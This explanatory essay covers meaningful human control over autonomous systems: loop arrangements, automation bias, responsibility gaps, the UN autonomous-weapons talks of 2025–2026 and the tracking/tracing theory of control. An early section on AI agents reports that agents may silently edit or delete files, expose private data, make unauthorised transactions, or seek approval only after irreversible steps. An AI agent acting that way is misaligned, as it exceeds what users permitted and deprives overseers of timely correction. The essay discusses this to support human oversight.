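# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems and the EU expert group's guidance

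## What human control over an autonomous system means

Meaningful human control is the idea that people, not machines, should control what an autonomous system does, in a way that lets them prevent harm and answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 introduced it in 2013. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have since applied it to cars, medical software and programs that act on a computer user's behalf. European Union documents use the term "human oversight" for much the same aim, meaning the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop a system. In their survey *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) report broad agreement on the ideal but considerable disagreement about how to put it into practice. Part of the difficulty is the word "control", since a person can have a working switch and still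 be unable to use it well.

### What makes a system autonomous

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define the term more loosely, as any hardware or software that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it. Toasters and land mines both meet this looser definition. Both use very simple mechanical switches and work without anyone's involvement once they are set, but they perform different tasks. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without saying which task it performs alone.

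A self-driving car's computer uses sensor data to work out where the lane runs and what else is on the road, then steers, accelerates and brakes without anyone commanding the individual movements. A person still chooses the destination and perhaps the route. The car is therefore autonomous for only some functions, and an occupant who controls where it goes may have no control over whether it hits something on the way.

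A newer example is the AI agent, an autonomous system that runs on an AI model and takes many steps, using software tools, to reach a goal. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a fault in a payment program. The agent searches the project's files, plans a repair, edits several files, runs a command that tests the result, reads the error messages and revises its plan. The programmer specified none of these steps and may never learn of some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that agents may silently edit or delete files, make private data public or carry out financial transactions that nobody authorised, and that they produce intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them. A car can steer, accelerate and brake, but an agent that runs commands can do most of what the user's account permits, so nobody can list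 all its possible actions and test them beforehand.

### A stop button in the wrong room

In a hypothetical case, a driverless shuttle carries staff around a hospital site, and an attendant in an office can stop it by pressing a button. The office has no window or camera feed. When the shuttle reverses towards a child, the attendant could prevent the injury but doesn't press the button because they can't see the danger.

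The attendant can intervene but does not know when to. It would be unfair to blame the attendant for the injury, though whoever put the button in that office may deserve blame. Being able to intervene, knowing when to intervene and being answerable for the result are separate matters, and installing a stop button provides only the first.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call these notions causal power and epistemic access. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It excludes pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that malfunctions or raising objections that everybody in the workplace ignores by default. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including knowledge of an action that would avert the risk. To be effective, an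 overseer, the person who monitors a system or approves its actions, must also have self-control and actually want to reduce the risk. A job can destroy self-control if it is too uneventful for any normal person to keep their mind on it. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. If that is right, an employer cannot make someone responsible by writing their name on a form if they lack the power or the knowledge.

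Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some kinds of liability require only a causal connection to the harm, so a court might well make the shuttle's owner pay. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding someone criminally responsible without these is unfair, and prosecutors would have difficulty securing a conviction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that causal influence amounts to control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the outcome but has neither the information nor the options to direct it.

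Power and knowledge may be harder to separate in people's experience than in theory. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, compared participants who had a meaningful choice with participants who had none. Those without a choice unsurprisingly perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, but they also felt less knowledgeable. These findings are about how responsible people feel, and they do not settle whom it would be fair to blame.

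### In the loop and on the loop

Human control is usually described by where a person stands in relation to the system's decisions. A person is in the loop when the system waits before acting on each decision so that the person can intervene. A person is on the loop when the system acts without waiting, but the person monitors it and can step in. If nobody can intervene, people are out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz use the terms this way for machines generally, and the EU expert group on AI later gave its own definitions. A programmer is in the loop when an agent asks permission before each command, and on the loop when the agent keeps running while the programmer watches the commands scroll past. A driver who watches a car steer itself is also on the loop.

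Each arrangement has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest form of control, but also the slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance declines over time. The book also lists a newer arrangement, called "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review overall performance. This works at large scale, but reviewers are late to see harm to an individual.

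Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't show whether the person can exercise control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classed a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the person on the loop might as well have been absent. It cited the C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to the warfare analyst Peter W. Singer, its operator had half a second to override it. With AI agents, the chance to veto may come too late. If an opaque agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this notification, not control. It also rejects the idea that "human in the loop" is a safeguard that a system either has or lacks. A person may approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch a stream of actions or inspect the finished product, and sees different information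 in each role.

### What an overseer has to understand

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, refer to situational understanding as situation awareness. In the standard account, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future.

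A fatal crash in 2016, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use as an example, illustrates the levels. A car in autonomous mode hit a large white truck because its software had misclassified the truck as part of the sky, and the driver died. To prevent the crash, a driver would have had to perceive the truck ahead and notice that the car was not slowing down. Comprehension would have meant realising from this that the car had not recognised an obstacle. Projection would have meant seeing that the car would reach the truck within seconds and that the driver had to brake immediately. A driver who only sees the truck may reasonably assume that the car has detected it too. Supervising is harder than driving in this way, because the supervisor has to know how the car has interpreted the road as well as what is on it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 28 metres for every second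 the driver spends wondering whether it will brake.

A person supervising a software agent may have no equivalent of a driver's view through the windscreen. The agent's plans, tool choices and written reasoning form a dense record spread over several components, and Mitchell and colleagues note that it can be impossible in practice to tell even why the agent changed its plan. Decades of experiments have tested whether people who monitor automation reach Endsley's third level in time.

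Automation bias can also lead overseers to make mistakes when the evidence is in front of them. It is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A definition that Sterz and colleagues quote describes it as a mental shortcut, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Psychologists distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person does what the system recommends without checking it, or despite signs that it is wrong. For example, the agent proposes to delete a folder as unused, and the programmer approves although the listing on the screen shows that a colleague changed it that morning. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, although other sources would have revealed it.

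The programmer's failing differs from the shuttle attendant's and needs a different remedy. A window would help the attendant, but the programmer did not check information that was already available. General suspicion is not a remedy either, because people who trust a system too little override correct outputs, as Sterz and colleagues also point out.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm that an autonomous system causes and for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The term goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among real alternatives. Under this principle, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as the manual describes, because the manual lets the operator predict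 its behavior. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility falls on the manufacturer.

Matthias then considers a vehicle on Mars that a technician on Earth steers by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society accepts the loss as an accident. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the terrain it crosses, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its path. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that led there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle's choice was based on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias argues that as such machines spread, these cases will stop being rare accidents, and society must either give the machines up, which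 Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or live with harms for which the traditional rules hold nobody responsible.

The argument has a weak point, because a manufacturer that could not predict this particular fall may still have been able to foresee falls of this sort, and people are held responsible for risks they knowingly create. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of its dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily produce a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept itself is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control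 misalignments.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, keep the concept of a responsibility gap but think Matthias described only one form of it, the lack of anyone to blame. Other gaps open when a doctor cannot explain a software diagnosis to a patient, when a public agency cannot account for decisions it makes with a private company's system, or when engineers do not see preventing harm as part of their job. None of these gaps requires a learning machine. Large bureaucracies have always been able to spread a decision over so many people that no individual is culpable. Automated driving involves more parties (the driver, the car maker, its software suppliers, the licensing agency, other drivers whose data trained the system) and makes the outcome harder for any of them to foresee.

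### When, by whom and with what knowledge

Accounts of meaningful human control differ most visibly over when someone must exercise it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that, in the weapons debate, one proposal relies on correct planning and choice of means before an operation, while another requires a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes control by design from the "finger on the button", an operator's power to break off an engagement as a last resort. A car manufacturer faces the same choice. It can design automated steering to work only on motorways, or it can rely on the driver to take over.

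*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, always relative to a particular party and a particular level. A taxi company may be firmly in control of its driverless fleet while a passenger in one of the cars controls only the destination. Saying that "humans" control the fleet therefore leaves unclear which humans do. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which concerns military robots, would replace the term "control" with "command", partly because it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them so that an operator can directly oversee what they do.

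Accounts of human control differ on what the responsible person must know. Liu and Xu require an understanding of how the AI system makes its decisions. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and avert it. How demanding either standard is depends on when it applies. A designer who sets limits months ahead has to anticipate the conditions the system will meet, but has time to run tests and consult others. The driver behind the white truck needed to reach all three of Endsley's levels alone and within a few seconds, after a stretch of road on which the car had probably needed no help.

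## Human control in the debate on autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British defence policy. In March 2013 a minister had told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was less categorical. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, then added that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry considered this "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

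Article 36 thought the minister's promise was too vague to rule anything out. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so almost any weapon is under human control in a loose sense. The group asked for control over each individual attack and listed three requirements, without presenting the list as complete. Operators and planners need information about the target area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

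### From three requirements to four

A paper that Article 36 (2016) prepared for a UN meeting expanded the list to four elements. The new element is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon responds in ways people can expect. A reliable one seldom fails, and when it does, it fails without causing the outcomes its designers wanted to avoid. A transparent one works in a way its users can understand. The other three elements are accurate information for the user, timely human judgment and action (with the possibility of intervening later), and accountability, which now extends beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology.

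To have accurate information, the user of a weapon has to know what else it might mistake for its target. If it strikes heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, the user has to know which other objects give off such a pattern and whether any are nearby. This information also becomes outdated. A commander who has just seen an empty road can be fairly confident that it will stay empty for the next five minutes, but not for the next five hours, when a bus may come along. Article 36 infers that a weapon is under less human control if it operates alone over a larger area or for a longer time. This is true only when the environments are equally complex, since a commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a few streets.

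Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, arrived at a somewhat different list by studying how armed forces already use weapons as well as what campaigners were asking for. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. They also require the weapon to be properly designed and tested, and its operators to be trained. Their list includes training, which Article 36's does not, but leaves out accountability because they treat it as a result of commanders deciding with enough information. They also don't require a chance to intervene after launch. They give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers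 then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, and a definition that excluded it would also rule out missiles that air forces have long used.

They also warned that, without a clear definition, the phrase could become an "empty platitude". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted in 2014 that people had already begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left it unclear whether the person was meant to control the weapon, its critical functions or the attack. Article 36 answered in 2016 that the openness was deliberate and that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states defined the control they had in mind. The group preferred "meaningful" because it states a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests something human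 rather than merely administrative.

### The case for requiring human control

States have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts especially harmful weapons. Article 36's main argument to them is that the law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose suitable means and call the attack off in certain circumstances. They must also judge whether destroying the target would bring a military advantage at that time. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next until a person has made a new legal judgment and can act on it. In its view, better technology would make no difference, because a machine that runs its program is not applying the law, however accurate the results.

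Much then depends on what counts as one attack. The group Article 36 accepts that a single attack can involve several strikes on several objects. A commander could therefore describe a week of autonomous strikes across a province as one attack and assess its legality once. The group itself cites this danger as a reason why national reviews of new weapons will not be enough, since reviewers would be applying a concept of attack that those weapons had already broadened.

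Another argument for human control is moral. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no formula determines when harm becomes excessive. The British doctrine of 2011 treated this as a problem that would be difficult for a machine to solve. Article 36 replied in its 2013 paper that the rule has no definitive solution and calls for a moral agent who is free to obey or break it. This is a claim about who ought to judge proportionality and does not show that people judge it well, so someone who cares only about how many civilians die could reject it.

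Campaigners also appeal to accountability. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots told a UN meeting that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a military form of the responsibility gap, in which a weapon malfunctions and strikes a target that no one chose. But a commander who knew the weapon might malfunction could still be responsible for launching it. Accountability is therefore at least as strong a reason to limit what commanders may launch as to have someone watch the weapon in flight. The case for such limits is stronger still because a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets.

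On 1 September 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross's delegate addressed the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The delegate also said that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

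The ICRC (2026) recommends that a future treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse, by contrast, becomes a military objective when soldiers fire from it and may stop being one when they leave, and a weapon programmed earlier may not detect the change.

### Appropriate judgment and existing law

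The United States applies a different standard. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander may exercise this judgment well before the weapon selects a target. The Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, and the United States largely favours letting individual states impose controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

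At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate also called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Russia wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Its delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law already applies in full, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

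Those who claim that existing law suffices have a serious argument, because the same rules bind a soldier who fires a rifle and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Scharre describe a school of thought that treats meaningful human control as a way to ensure that weapons can comply with those rules, with no separate legal force. They ask what problem an extra requirement would solve if an autonomous weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate. In answer, they point to accountability, moral responsibility and the risk of weapons that are legal when they work properly but unsafe when they fail.

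Another objection concerns time pressure. In the debate on 1 September, Singapore's delegate criticised a proposal that people should retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. The delegate cited an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when no operator could intervene meaningfully. Systems working at that speed can also go wrong, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgment through the system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it.

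Singapore's example counts against a duty of constant supervision, but not against limits on area, duration or type of target, which a commander can set before any missile arrives. Israel's list even includes such limits. States still disagree on whether international law should prescribe them. At the September meeting, Austria's delegate warned that many differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. British policy in 2013 illustrates the danger, since the government promised permanent human control but also held that an attack without it could be lawful.

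Voluntary commitments, which the US prefers to a treaty, have lost support. More than 60 countries, including the US, signed a Blueprint for Action at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the agreement that followed.

### What the UN draft text asks of commanders

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening in any of those steps. A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its user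 employs it only to destroy objects. The description excludes software that only recommends targets to a person who then decides.

Before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, the chair explained how states should read the revised wording. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that whether a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that personnel have selected, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the system selects the targets. A weapon sent to attack "any tank in this valley" is therefore still a lethal autonomous weapon, because the system selects which tanks to strike.

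The December draft prohibits the use of such weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If a commander wants to send an armed drone to find and destroy air-defence radars, for example, a person in a responsible chain of command must assess the legal position, including the effects of letting the drone identify and engage targets. The commander limits the types of target, the length of the flight, the area and the number of strikes, and confines the drone to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The drone may not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for instance by learning in flight that trucks are worth attacking. Someone must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must carry a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

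The draft also says that states should train operators and commanders, give them interfaces they can understand and take steps against automation bias. It contains no figures, so a commander could comply by setting a time limit of ten minutes or ten days if the context justified it. The Red Cross delegate acknowledged in September that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and argued that this made them a minimum that states could not treat as optional. The December draft, however, introduces them with "should". Bangladesh's delegate complained that phrases in a later version, such as "can limit" and "taking into account", risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada's delegate, by contrast, denied that the measures were cumulative obligations.

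### The words "human" and "predictable"

The dispute over timing had been explicit since 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states, for a consultation that year, whether humanitarian law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand. In September 2026 the dispute turned to word order, after the chair had proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment".

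Israel supported the change because the old wording presented judgment and control as a single concept, which encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, and that the essential element is human judgment in applying the law. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one on the understanding that humans would exercise the control. Bangladesh's delegate wanted assurance that a reference to direct or indirect control would not make human involvement remote or procedural, and insisted that judgment "must remain meaningful" in the circumstances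 where force is applied.

The new order prevailed, and Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, an operator need not be watching when the weapon strikes. The Red Cross would agree with Turkey about constant direct control, but it regards the limits on a weapon's use as already required by law.

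Another dispute concerned requirements for the weapons themselves. The draft before the September session contained provisions to ensure autonomous weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and Human Rights Watch asked states to preserve them. The final report left all four out. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames several states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text, but does not attribute each deletion to a particular government. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

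The deletion matters because a commander cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable. Predictability and reliability were among the items Article 36 added to its list in 2016. Part of the idea survives, since the chair told the preparatory meeting that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement may oblige a state to test a weapon thoroughly, but it gives investigators less to rely on after a disputed strike, because a commander may have understood the weapon's likely effects even if no one can trace why it chose a particular target.

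### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision even with a majority in favour. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

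Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate. On the first day, a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the conference and Russia held up the talks, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and by midweek Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

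In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording through the final night. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement in a diplomatic text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the text referred to a "framework protocol", then to a protocol, and later to an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the screen in the closed meeting showed a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions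 and restrictions was gone.

Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result, and it relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but its main points agree with other reports. The states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and they gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to do so. Jurist reports that the states will not decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, when the group is to make a recommendation. The conference therefore did not adopt a treaty or agree to negotiate one.

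Of the two main opponents, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons and also raised procedural objections. Løvold holds both countries responsible for weakening the proposal earlier in the week, but says only Russia resisted the word "negotiate" at the last minute.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold thinks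 states that are serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

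## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The delegates in Geneva argued for years about when people must exercise control over a weapon, without agreeing on what control is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both then at Delft University of Technology, had proposed an answer in 2018. Van den Hoven has also advised the European Commission on ethics. They wanted a theory that engineers could turn into design requirements, and they took it from the philosophy of free will, which asks how much control people need over their conduct to be responsible for it. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in its design or use understands it and is in a position to answer for what it does.

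### From a person's own actions to a machine's

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as their genes or upbringing. Libertarians think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes, and sceptics think nobody is responsible for anything. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes if those actions come about in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism partly because it allows them to examine how a decision came about, including the machine's part in it. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power to decide, delegating a decision to a machine might remove responsibility for it altogether.

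They adopt the theory of "guidance control", which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. It requires the process behind an action to be responsive to reasons. If the person had a strong reason to act differently, the process would lead them to recognise it and act on it, at least in a fairly broad range of circumstances. A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but still be unable to leave the house. The behaviour comes from the person's own mind, but their fear prevents them from acting on the reason.

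Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own. People must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept the blame for the result.

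This theory concerns one person's mental processes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to drones and cars because they hold that a tool can be part of the process by which a person decides and acts. In their version, the responsiveness requirement becomes tracking and the ownership requirement becomes tracing.

### Tracking and its counterfactual test

To make responsiveness precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Suppose some viewers turn on the Wimbledon final and see Federer win match point against Nadal, but rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. The viewers switch off, play resumes, and Federer wins again. Their belief that he is the champion is true, and they had good grounds for it, but they did not know it, because they would have believed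 the same thing if he had lost.

The same test applies to a machine. Take a commander who relies on a system to report whether there are children at a target. A correct report today is not enough. Two conditional statements must both hold:

- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.
- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.

A faulty detector that never reports children fails this test, even though it is correct whenever the target area is empty. Another of their examples is a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To expose the fault, testers would have had to change the background and keep the animal the same, because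 more pictures of the same kind would not have revealed it.

Tracking requires a system to respond both to facts and to the moral reasons of the people who use it. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour must be able to change with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, so a machine-learning system that works with probabilities can qualify. The threshold depends on the setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

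### Tracing and the people behind the system

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car at that moment. The driver is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. Tracing extends this reasoning to cases with several people and a machine.

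Airline pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. If the system prevents a pilot from doing their duty, the pilot may be responsible for not having checked it beforehand. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

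Tracing requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Technical knowledge and moral awareness can easily be split between different people, which leaves a responsibility gap even when the organisation as a whole has both. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for using it properly, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

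### Control with and without an operator

The tracking and tracing conditions explain why the operator who presses a button by reflex may control nothing. Suppose a weapon's software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. The light comes on and the operator presses the button as usual. Tracking fails because the presence of the bus makes no difference to what the weapon and its operator do together. Tracing also fails because the operator has never learned which objects the software confuses with each other.

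Conversely, a system may be under control even when nobody is operating it. Mark Roorda argued that an autonomous weapon is under control if its commanders have followed NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the principle, because a person's reasons can govern an outcome even if that person is far away and made the decision long before. The principle supports Israel's position in the debate over autonomous weapons.

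Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt, however, that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. An official procedure can assign all of this to a general who is unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agreed with the weapons' critics that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they initiated attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

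### Braking now and getting home safely

A driver usually has several reasons for the same movement of the wheel. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange these reasons by their distance from the behaviour they explain. A proximal reason is simple and close in time to the action, such as the intention to brake now or to steer right. A distal reason is more general and remote, such as the plan to get home safely, and carrying it out involves many smaller intentions. Laws and social norms are more distal still, and belong to governments and societies more than to the driver. A train passenger may have only the distal reason of reaching a certain city by noon, with no intentions about speed or track.

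Whether a reason is proximal depends on relative distance. A vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command from Earth is responding to a proximal reason despite the signal delay, because the command concerns a single movement.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this scale to the dual-mode vehicle, a car that a person can drive or that can steer itself under a person's supervision. Their example is the Tesla that hit a white truck in 2016. Such a car slows down when the driver brakes, takes over when the driver turns on the automation, and gives control back when the driver touches the wheel or pedals. It responds to all these proximal reasons, and the Tesla would have stopped before hitting the truck if the driver had braked in time.

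The driver also intended to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that reason. Its sensors failed to detect the truck. Earlier, when the driver ignored repeated warnings to stay ready, the car could not recognise that he was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Until the crash, it would have behaved the same way if he had not cared whether he reached his destination. The manufacturer argued that he had not monitored the car properly, which may be true. But a car that depends on its driver's attention and keeps going without it responds only to the driver's most immediate intentions.

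More automation can therefore mean more human control. For example, a car that pulls over when its driver stops responding relies less on the driver's input but serves the driver's plan better.

The paper also sketches a rule for resolving conflicts between reasons. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and otherwise follows the most proximal reason available. In one of its two stories, Lucy is steering by hand through fog and does not see a wrecked car ahead. Her car swerves around the wreck because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home. In the other, John sees the wreck and wants to drive past. His car ignores the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to offer help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan for the evening.

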